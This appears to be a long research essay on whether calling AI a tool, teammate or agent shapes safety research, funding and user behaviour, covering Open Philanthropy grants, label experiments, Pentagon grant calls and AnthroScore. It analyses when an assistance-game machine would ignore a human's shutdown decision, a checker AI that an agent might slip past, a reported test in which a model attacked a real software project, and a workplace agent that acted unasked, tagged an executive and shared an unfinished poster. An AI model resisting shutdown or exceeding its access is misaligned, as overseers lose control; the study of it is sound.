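His first large change of mind concerned AI researchers more than tools. In 2012 he had guessed that few computer scientists endorsed the institute's warnings because they had a strong counter-argument they weren't bothering to publish. His best guess at that argument was the distinction between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he found that most AI researchers weren't interested in the subject. He had predicted a much worse reception for Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he saw no AI researcher criticise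 it with anything like his tool argument. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he called this new understanding of the experts the most important factor.

Karnofsky had assumed that tools would be easier to build than agents and that people would be able to see how the tools reached their answers. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning made him doubt both assumptions. He did not give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

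Open Philanthropy began funding research before Karnofsky had settled the question of tools versus agents. In 2015 it contributed $1,186,000 to a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute because the $6 million already available would have left promising proposals unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. Its background report from the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the possibility that tools would come before agents as a major uncertainty and cited Karnofsky's 2012 criticism.

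In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. It was the funder's largest grant in the field so far, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy (2016) wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and valued Russell's standing as the co-author of a leading textbook. Russell already had about $280,000 from DARPA, so defense money was also supporting his group.

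MIRI, the organisation most committed to viewing AI as an agent, did less well. Open Philanthropy reviewed five of its best recent results, all from a programme called "Agent Foundations". Reviewers compared them, taken together, to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead, which was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

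Later grants were larger. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years. The Berkeley centre's renewal was $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI safety research. The tool idea had been one of his reasons for scepticism, so it probably helped delay the funding. But he dropped it largely because of how experts behaved and how the technology developed. His view of agents also does not explain who received the grants, since Russell and MIRI both worked on goal-pursuing machines. Russell got more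 because the funder thought his centre would do more for the field.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 2025), which sells AI agents.

### A machine that doesn't know its own goal

Russell's group tried to make agents safer by leaving them uncertain about what they are supposed to achieve. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. In it, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by watching what the person does.

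An assistance game differs from the inverse reinforcement learning that the Army used on its robots. With inverse reinforcement learning, a careless designer might make a robot pursue the reward it infers as if that reward were its own. A robot that watches somebody fetch coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, rather than to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the person also knows that the robot is learning and can choose to demonstrate things more clearly.

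The same researchers used a simple version to ask whether a machine would let somebody switch it off. Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists this among the centre's projects. Suppose the convoy software from the earlier example can send the trucks down a side road. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the officer and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The officer knows which value is correct. The software can act at once, shut down, or propose the route and let the officer decide.

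| Choice | If the route is good (0.6) | If the route is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a perfect judge decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Deferring is best because the officer will stop the bad route and allow the good one. The officer's decision gives the software information it lacks, so the software has a reason to leave the off switch alone even without orders.

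Real officers make mistakes. If the officer gets the decision wrong with probability *e*, whichever kind of route it is, the average value of deferring becomes:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

If the officer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, deferring is still worth 3.2. Above an error rate of about 43 per cent (6 ÷ 14), the software would do better to shut down.

That margin shrinks as the software becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good route at 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 on average and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so ignoring the officer is better whenever the officer is wrong more than about 9.5 per cent of the time. This is fine if the software's confidence is justified. But if its designers gave it wrong assumptions about what the officer might want, it could become confident about the wrong thing and ignore the officer. Ryan Carey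 made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that errors in the machine's starting assumptions can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

The calculation also rests on a more basic assumption, that the software and the officer have the same payoffs. Researchers who worry about agents doubt this because they don't know how to ensure that training gives a machine the intended goal. If training had made on-time delivery the software's goal in itself, the officer's veto would only be an obstacle to that goal.

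Experiments on human-machine teams relied on the same assumption. Assistance games expressed it mathematically, although they came from researchers who thought of AI as an agent. Russell's group did at least ask how the machine could find out what the goal was.

### Language models in both modes

The first widely used language models looked more like Karnofsky's tools than the institute's agents. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Karnofsky was therefore partly right to expect that powerful tools might come before powerful agents, but the gap was short, as companies were already selling agents by 2025.

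Karnofsky was also right that developers can often separate working out an answer from acting on it. The same language model can suggest a command in one product and run it in another. But developers let models act because customers wanted it, as Branwen had predicted. Branwen also noted that GPT-3, an earlier model trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well. Training a model on human writing gives it some ability to plan and pursue goals, so leaving out the instruction to act no longer guarantees a system that only provides information, as a map does.

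Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, revived the case for non-agent AI in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would have no lasting goals, and its training would not reward it for what happened after somebody read its answers. Training it this way addresses Yudkowsky's worry about a program that chooses its answers by their effect on the user.

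Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. If an agent proposed to delete a set of files, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. This could answer Branwen's point about speed, because software would do the checking. But a capable agent would still be operating, and under pressure to succeed it might find harmful actions that the checker rates as safe.

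Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began in June 2025 with nearly $30 million to pursue the tool idea. The Financial Times reported that the donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also given money to MIRI. Karnofsky had tried out the tool idea in a conversation with Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the word "tool" on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades, as people learned to use them. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the view that it is a separate species. They want companies and governments to control AI through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and the ordinary methods of computer security, rather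 than by building a new kind of machine.

They also doubt that researchers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put many of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters.

This approach works well against harm that depends on access. When one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a July 2026 test, a security engineer could reasonably ask why it had an internet connection, while a researcher who saw it as an agent would ask why it attacked. Limiting permissions becomes harder as companies sell agents mainly on their ability to use a customer's files, accounts and passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable on less important work, but Branwen's argument gives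 a reason to doubt that competitors will always wait.

### Which research each description led to

| Description | Main question | Research that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that displays options | Can a person understand and check the answer? | Explanations, calibrated confidence, user interfaces |
| Agent with a utility function | What will it do to reach its goal? | Reasoning about itself, tampering with rewards, resistance to shutdown |
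| Player in an assistance game | How can it learn a goal that only the person knows? | Learning values from behaviour, the off-switch problem |
| Collection of services | What happens when AI automates AI development? | Limits on each service, oversight of development |
| Scientist AI | Can a predictor stay free of goals? | World models with probabilities, checks on agents |
| Normal technology | Which institutions keep it under control? | Studies of adoption, audits, limited permissions |

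Several of these topics would have attracted researchers whether AI was called a tool, a teammate or an agent. Making AI decisions easier to understand best fits Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool, but Open Philanthropy listed it in 2015 among ways to reduce the risk of losing control of an agent. The Army also wanted its robots' decisions to be easier to understand, and the National Academies wanted the same of AI teammates.

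The concern about reward tampering depends more on describing AI as an agent. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), Karnofsky explained it with software that learns to play video games by maximising the score. If a more capable system could reach its own reward sensor, it might set the sensor to the maximum and then avoid being switched off. People would not look for this problem in a tool such as a route map. But the concern also came from the technology, because reinforcement learning trains software to maximise a reward.

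Critch and Krueger (2020) tried to choose research topics without relying on the word "tool" or "agent". In *ARCHES*, they introduced the term "prepotence" for AI that people could not stop and that would affect the world at least as much as humanity does. They then examined how 29 research areas could help prevent human extinction. Either a single agent or a collection of services could be prepotent, so the term focuses attention on what people could no longer control.

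The agent description most clearly influenced MIRI's mathematics. Four of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 concerned how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, which a planning tool would also need to do. The fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, which matters most if the system will rewrite itself. Yudkowsky had said in 2012 that this was the one topic he would give less attention if he were building a tool. The reviewer found the paper technically impressive, but Open Philanthropy's advisers thought Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

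## Experiments on whether the label changes how people treat the machine

Psychologists can give the same machine different labels and test whether people treat it differently, an experiment nobody can run on the history of MIRI or the Army's robots. Some similar studies also change the machine or compare an AI partner with a human one, so they don't isolate the effect of the label.

### A beast or a virus

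The best-known evidence that one word can change how people reason about policy comes from a study of crime, not machines. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

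In the first experiment, with 485 students, roughly three-quarters of the beast group wanted more enforcement, such as catching and jailing criminals, compared with a little over half of the virus group. The virus group was more supportive of social reforms such as reducing poverty. Participants said the crime figures had influenced them and did not mention the metaphor.

Two later experiments are more relevant to whether words steer research. In one, 185 people chose which of four issues to investigate further: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. Whether the report's first sentence said "beast" or "virus" affected their choice. In the other, which tested another 190 people, the researchers moved that sentence to the end of the report, and the difference disappeared. They inferred that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next. If so, the word "teammate"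 would have the most effect on someone who hears it before learning what the machine does.

A follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect even in people who could not remember the metaphor. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, did not find it in four experiments. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and tested a text without phrases that could support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw. Each of the first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers therefore made the fourth large enough to look for a small effect.

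In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since the first experiment and that the metaphors still had an effect. The effect may well be real, but it seems to depend on the exact text and the state of opinion, and the first experiment probably overstated its size.

### A chatbot that promises little

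Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) ran an early test with AI in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 260 participants each read a description of a chatbot and then planned a trip with it. Some descriptions suggested low competence, for example by comparing the chatbot to a toddler, and others suggested high competence. People secretly wrote the chatbot's replies, as in the Wizard of Oz studies of drone crews, without knowing which description each participant had read.

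Participants who had read a description suggesting the chatbot had low competence rated it more highly and were more willing to use it, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. In a separate study, people were more eager to try a chatbot whose description suggested competence and warmth. A company looking for new customers therefore has a reason to oversell its product, even if those customers end up disappointed.

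This was two years before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot that could plan a trip well. Users now have much more experience with chatbots, so a short description may affect them less. The descriptions were also about the chatbot's ability, while "tool" and "teammate" describe its role.

### Teammate, support or tool

*What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026) directly tests whether the role labels affect how much of a mind people see in an AI system. Psychologists divide this perception into agency, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and conscious experience, the capacity to feel.

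The researchers first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to see more agency and capacity for experience in it. The survey cannot show which came first, since people may call a system a teammate because it already seems to have a mind.

The researchers then ran two experiments in which undergraduates read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first, with 485 students, the newcomer was a person or an AI system, and the text called the newcomer a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the agency of the AI "teammate" at 4.68 out of 7 and that of the AI "support" at 4.35, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label made no difference to how they saw a human newcomer, perhaps because people already know roughly what a person can do.

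The second experiment, with 505 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" for AI only. Calling the system a "teammate" led students to attribute more agency and experience to it, but had mixed effects on whether they would accept it.

| Rating of the AI system | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Effect of "teammate" apart from perceived mind |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
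| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact with it | +0.13 | −0.35 |

Students who saw more agency in the system found it more useful, so the word "teammate" helped in that respect. But among students who saw the same amount of mind in it, those who had read "teammate" tended to rate it lower. These effects partly cancelled out, and a simple comparison of the labels showed no significant difference on two of the three ratings. The researchers suggest that "teammate" may also make people fear for their jobs.

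Splitting an effect this way assumes that nothing else influences both how much mind people see in the system and how useful they find it, but general enthusiasm for technology could easily do so. The researchers also excluded 445 of the 950 students for failing attention and comprehension checks, and those who remained may have read the label unusually carefully. None of them used the system, and the researchers think a label may have its largest effect when people judge AI from a brief description.

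*Cracking the Case Together* (2026) found that people who saw an AI system as a teammate or colleague felt more team cohesion and had more collaborative conversations with it. As in the employee survey, a pleasant conversation may have made the system seem like a teammate.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on describing AI as an agent. On average, the idea that an AI system was sentient changed people's reactions more than the idea that it was autonomous. Safety researchers can call a system an agent without thinking it feels anything, so the word may affect the public less than a description that suggests the system is sentient.

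### Who takes the blame

Shneiderman fears that people who see a machine as a partner will let it share the blame for mistakes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments on blame. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The first member was a person, either the participant or someone else, and the second was a human colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

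| Experiment | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | With a human colleague | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial details | Someone else | 51 | 65 |
| 2 | (same) | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
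| 4 | (same) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

In every comparison, the person got more of the blame when the other member was an AI system. In the first experiment, people took 7 points more responsibility themselves, a small effect. The later differences were larger. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but four similar results make a fluke unlikely.

The researchers think people hold the human responsible because AI seems less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for 5 points of the average 12-point gap. Neither seeing less of a mind in the AI nor feeling threatened by it explained the result.

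These results do not contradict Shneiderman, because the experiments compared an AI partner with a human partner, while his fear is about an AI partner compared with a tool. Suppose the loan officer who takes 48 points of responsibility beside an AI partner would take 80 (an invented figure) after using a spreadsheet. Calling the AI a partner would then greatly reduce the responsibility the officer takes, even though a human colleague would reduce it more.

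If the researchers' explanation is right, the result could reverse as machines gain more freedom. They suggest testing this with an AI system that has broad authority to act. They measured whom people hold responsible, which may differ from whom a court would hold liable.

### Checking the work of "ALEX-3"

Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the consulting firm BCG compared a tool with something like a teammate. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, they asked managers in finance and human resources to check five documents for errors in 20 minutes. They told the managers that the author was an AI tool, a human employee called Alex or an AI employee called ALEX-3, but the documents were the same in each case. 813 managers gave usable responses.

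The description made no significant difference across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers behaved as Shneiderman predicted. Those who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents checked them about 16% less intensively than those who thought a tool had. They also relied more on further checks by others and put more of the responsibility on the AI.

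The group was small, however. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. If the same was true of the 813, the group had about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each description. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention this group, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them. The ALEX-3 description also included a name and made the manager its supervisor, so the descriptions differed by more than one word.

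BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was described as an employee. It omits that this result came from a subgroup and that there was no overall effect, so a company relying on it would greatly overestimate the evidence against AI "employees".

### Sharing money with an AI player

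Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, measured what people did when money was at stake. Three people and a computer-controlled player formed a group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. A player who put in one token therefore got back:

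1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 tokens

Each player earned the most by keeping all their tokens, but if all four gave everything, each finished the round with 150 tokens instead of 100. The fourth player was always a program. Some groups were told it was an AI, and others were told it was a person.

The 236 participants gave almost the same amount in both cases, with an average difference of 0.4 tokens. The group's contributions in the previous round predicted what participants gave much better than the label did. Because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, Mutzner and colleagues also ran a test that ruled out a gap of more than 5 tokens in either direction. But this test treated participants as independent, although members of the same group influence each other, so the real margin of error is probably wider.

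The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Its strategy made no significant difference either, because participants saw only the group's total, not individual contributions. People who barely reacted to whether the fourth player gave everything or nothing had little reason to react to its label. The result may apply to large online projects where nobody can see individual contributions, but it may not apply to pilots, who know exactly which aircraft failed to turn.

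In a survey after the game, participants in the AI groups said they saw the program more as a tool than as a teammate, even though it had been a full member of the group.

### An AI "teammate" at work

None of these experiments lasted more than about an hour. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a September 2026 field study, more than 20 teams at a large technology company used an AI agent for up to five months. It could read team chats and documents, schedule meetings, report software bugs and send messages without being asked. All the authors, including the agent's developers, work at Google. A separate group of researchers at the same company interviewed 17 users from 11 teams and analysed the results. The developers saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotations.

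The agent was good at finding lost information. When a manager asked it for an interesting design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and nobody had noticed. The manager approved the design. But the agent often misunderstood how the teams worked:

- It treated old notes as current and left comments on differences between drafts as if they were errors. One morning, a group of developers had to stop work to deal with them.
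- It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports meant for engineers.
- It posted a link to an unfinished poster that its author did not want to share yet.
- It reacted to requests for help in a group chat, so colleagues assumed someone was dealing with them, and nobody did.

Some users felt watched. The agent privately criticised the tone of a joke, and several people moved sensitive conversations to chats it could not read.

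People viewed the agent in different ways even when it was called a teammate. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, but a user outside that team said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Some users wanted it to challenge them as a good project manager would, while others thought only a human manager should give feedback.

Because the study had no comparison group, it can show that these problems happen and suggest what causes them, but not how common they are or whether the word "teammate" contributed. The developers had also changed the agent's behaviour along with its description, by telling it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate rather than a tool.

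The agent's access and freedom to act explain many of the failures. Software called a tool could also tag the wrong executive if it could report bugs without asking. The jokes, praise and comments on people's tone depended more on the idea of a teammate, because few engineers would add them to a bug tracker. To separate the causes, the company could give some teams the original agent and others a version with an impersonal manner, then introduce it as a tool to half the teams in each group.

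### From users to researchers

A label can influence ordinary users' first impressions of an AI system, especially how much of a mind they see in it. There is less evidence that the label changes what they do. The token game and the document check showed no overall effect on behaviour, although the game was a poor test of the label.

Expert researchers could be more or less sensitive to a label than these users. They know how a system works, so a label should influence them less. Wiles's managers, who were checking familiar kinds of documents, showed no overall effect. But a researcher may use the word "teammate" for years and learn it as a student, before seeing many of the machines. Learning it early could matter, because in the crime study the metaphor had an effect only when it came first.

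The experiments also do not measure how labels affect the choice of research topics. A student can rate an imaginary AI system without committing any resources, whereas a laboratory that chooses a research topic commits people and money for years and has to persuade reviewers and funders. The crime study's test of which issue people would investigate is the closest match, but its participants were not experts and did not have to do the investigating.

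A good test would give experienced researchers the same technical description of a machine, labeled a tool, a teammate or an agent, and ask which failures they would study first. This would be better than asking them whether the label influenced them, because they may not know. People who read about crime as a beast or a virus thought the statistics had persuaded them.

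## Evidence from grant calls and research papers

Grant calls and published papers record some of what funders and researchers do with their budgets. They show what changed, and when, more clearly than why.

### Sixteen years of Pentagon calls

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals. They started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023, and narrowed these to 9,292 from the Defense Department. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents.

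They used software to decide what to read closely. One program let them search by keyword, date and agency. Another grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed programmes that the Pentagon reissues regularly. They also built a topic model, which finds words that tend to appear together and sorts passages into themes. They settled on 40 themes to avoid making them too broad to mean much or too narrow to recognise.

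They then read three long-running series of calls for basic research, along with a selection from the 101 results of a search for "AI" in DARPA's calls from 2010 to 2023. In the basic research calls, they found a pattern they named "one small problem", in which the Pentagon praised a method, pointed out a weakness and offered money to fix it. In a 2021 call, for example, the Pentagon praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

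The description changed most clearly in the calls for a fellowship programme for university scientists. In 2016, the neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the interfaces under the same topic were meant to integrate soldiers with AI systems. AI also advanced a great deal in those years, which may explain the change, and the calls do not show whether the scientists who won fellowships changed their experiments.

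### Does teaming lead to more autonomy?

Widder and colleagues argue that the Pentagon's interest in human-machine teaming encourages automation in two steps. A machine must act and adapt by itself to be much of a partner, so a funder who wants partners pays for autonomy. The word "team" then reassures people that a human is still in control, which makes it easier to automate weapons further.

Some of the calls fit the first step well. In 2020 DARPA wanted software to estimate the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera, which it said was important for "human-computer teaming". Few engineers would want a tool to estimate its user's emotions. The camera would not show the wearer's face, so the software would have to rely on speech, head movements and other people's reactions.

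Other calls fit less well. In 2021 DARPA sought software that would help vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers had not predicted. Widder and colleagues discuss this call under teaming, but they quote a passage with no mention of teams, and a drone with a damaged wing needs to adapt whether or not it is called a teammate.

Two of Widder and colleagues' own examples point the other way. In 2010 DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could watch an area, recognise what people were doing and send alerts. By 2022 it wanted human analysts to work through images and video with a machine and teach it new concepts as they went. Widder and colleagues suggest that DARPA may have brought the analyst back because the earlier approach had reached its limits. If so, DARPA began to talk about collaboration after autonomy had fallen short.

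The second step, reassurance, is plausible because the Defense Science Board worried in 2012 that the word "autonomy" frightened military leaders. But showing that "teaming" calmed anyone would take evidence about its readers, such as officials or members of Congress, and grant calls do not provide that.

### A quotation from the wrong call

One of the main examples in this argument contains a mistake. Widder and colleagues describe DARPA's March 2019 SAIL-ON call as a request for machines with social skills. They quote a passage from it about AI's lack of progress in understanding humans, "the most important component" of its surroundings.

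That passage comes from a different call, DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), which launched the programme that later tested AI advisers in Minecraft. The other details attributed to SAIL-ON, including the standard "sensing channels" and the loss of contact with a key teammate, also come from the ASIST call. A different DARPA office had issued SAIL-ON three days earlier.

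DARPA's call *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) is about machines that cope when the rules change. It gives the examples of a program playing chess when the objective changes mid-game and one playing poker when sevens suddenly become wild. Researchers would measure whether the system detected the change and how well it responded. The call mentions human-machine collaboration only in a list of military uses. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme that February, it had given partnership more prominence, explaining that AI needed such abilities to "effectively partner with humans".

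Widder and colleagues mistakenly combined the title of one call with the contents of another, which undermines their objection that a programme about "open-world novelty" stayed inside a closed world of psychological models. The mistake doesn't affect their wider point about teaming, since ASIST was openly about teams.

DARPA's calls for ASIST and SAIL-ON show how much a funder can steer the researchers it pays. DARPA reserved one of ASIST's three parts for modelling people and teams. Applicants for that part had to propose testable hypotheses on subjects such as trust and nested mental models, and register their predictions in advance. The ASIST call also ruled out machines that performed services in the physical world. For SAIL-ON, DARPA wanted software that generated surprises and software that could handle them. A psychologist who studied teams had an obvious place in ASIST but almost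 none in SAIL-ON. However, the two calls described different problems, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the word "team".

### Who enlisted whom?

Widder and colleagues describe a "mutual enlistment" between academics and the Pentagon, in which researchers adopt military problems to win grants and military funders adopt the methods that researchers already favour.

Researchers can have a strong incentive to fit their work to funders' priorities. Carnegie Mellon University, where Gururaja works, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. Even calls for basic research contain hints about which proposals will win. One offers money for "blue sky" ideas with no particular product in mind but requires the work to relate to long-term national security.

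There is also good evidence that academic research influenced the calls. New techniques appeared in them shortly after becoming prominent in that research. Until about 2020, the Pentagon's calls often criticised deep learning, the method behind today's language models. One from 2018 referred to its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. By 2024 the fellowship programme's calls were promoting AI in mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. In revisions of a 2013 social science call, a question about how people come to believe things was reworded from "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm used in a kind of model that was then popular.

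Researchers and funders enlist each other, which makes the dates of calls and papers hard to interpret. A professor might tell a funder that machine teammates are the future, then win a grant under the call that the funder issues in response. The wording would appear in the call before it appeared in the professor's next papers, although the idea came from the professor. Something like this may have happened with human-autonomy teaming, where some researchers also advised the Pentagon. The calls also cannot show where the idea of a machine teammate began, because the collection starts in 2007, long after the Pilot's Associate.

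Widder and colleagues acknowledge that grant calls describe what an agency hopes to fund, and that studying the awarded contracts would deepen the analysis. They call their reading "indicative" and did not set out to measure how common each theme was. They are critics of military research and chose which passages to discuss, so another reader might have picked different ones.

Award records are also often unclear or incomplete, and *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grant notices, found grants involving AI that those records had missed as a result. The best evidence would therefore match each call to the projects it funded.

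### How AnthroScore works

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, in the abstracts of computer science papers. A writer who thinks of a machine as a colleague will probably use more human language about it, so this measure is relevant here, though it is not the same as a count of the words "tool", "teammate" and "agent".

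Their measure is a version of AnthroScore, which Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, had introduced. Software deletes the mention of the machine from a sentence, and a language model estimates which words would fit the gap. The score compares the probability of a human pronoun with that of "it":

*A* = ln[(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) ÷ *P*(it)]

Deleting "The model" from the sentence "The model struggles with long documents" leaves a gap. Suppose the probability of filling it is 0.03 for "he", 0.01 for "she" and 0.02 for "it" (all the probabilities here are invented). A human pronoun is then twice as likely as "it", so the score is ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.69. For "The model has 125 million parameters", the probabilities might be 0.001, 0.001 and 0.4, which gives ln(0.002 ÷ 0.4) = −5.3. Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences about a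 machine scores above zero.

By this standard, 34% of computer science abstracts were anthropomorphic in January 2023 and 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts that mention language models, the share rose from a little over 40% to 48%. In an archive of papers on language processing, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

Part of the recent increase could come from the counting method, which counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if even one sentence about a model scores above zero. If each such sentence has a 10% chance of doing so, an abstract with three of them has a 27% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9³), and one with five has a 41% chance. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts would therefore rise if researchers mentioned models more often, even if the individual sentences were no more anthropomorphic. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in the earlier study by averaging the scores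 of individual sentences, and they also found a rise between 2007 and 2023.

Ordinary technical terms can also raise the score. "Train" and "prompt" are among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, presumably because people train and prompt other people too. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples include a statement that language models "don't actually think". Still, when two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, the ones they considered anthropomorphic tended to score higher.

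Changes in the technology probably explain much of the rise in anthropomorphic language. In the language-processing papers, the increases coincided with major advances in neural networks. Among the ten largest categories of computer science and statistics papers, only machine learning papers used significantly more anthropomorphic language over time, so part of the overall rise came from the growing number of these papers.

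### Five assumptions about language models

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that human analogies limit the research people do. They identify five assumptions and suggest an alternative to each.

| Area | Assumption | What the human analogy has produced | Suggested alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best | Models that reason step by step in words | Reasoning in the model's internal numbers |
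| Alignment | Models should reason about human values | Training on people's preferences | Detailed rules for each role, and engineering methods that keep outputs within limits |
| Evaluation | Tests for people also suit models | Exams as benchmarks | Tests for weaknesses peculiar to language models |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour implies human-like intentions | Concepts such as "hallucination" and "deception" | Treating the behaviour as role-play |
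| Everyday use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat windows | Structured forms and guided steps |

Evaluation is a convincing example of how thinking of a model as a person can mislead researchers. An exam written for people tests for the mistakes that people make. Language models have other weaknesses, such as doing worse on tasks that were rare in their training data, and an examiner who pictures a student would have no reason to test for those.

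The assumption about intentions bears most directly on AI safety. A researcher who takes a model's false statement as a sign that it intends to deceive may start looking for a hidden goal. One who takes it as role-play may instead study which texts the model learned from and how later training changed its answers. Both approaches are worth pursuing, since a model that is only playing a fraudster could still empty a bank account it had access to. Safety researchers can also study goals without assuming a human-like mind, as Kenton and colleagues do with their test for agents.

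The evidence that wording affects research choices is much weaker than the evidence that wording has changed. Ibrahim and Cheng did not check whether researchers who write about models in human terms choose different experiments from those who don't. They call the alternatives under-explored without counting how many people work on each. Their examples of these alternatives come from published research, so the assumptions did not stop everyone from pursuing them.

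Some of the choices they criticise also have practical explanations. They describe splitting text into pieces of words as a human-like way to train a model, but engineers adopted it largely because it keeps the text short enough to process without too much computation. Exams became benchmarks partly because they already existed and came with answers.

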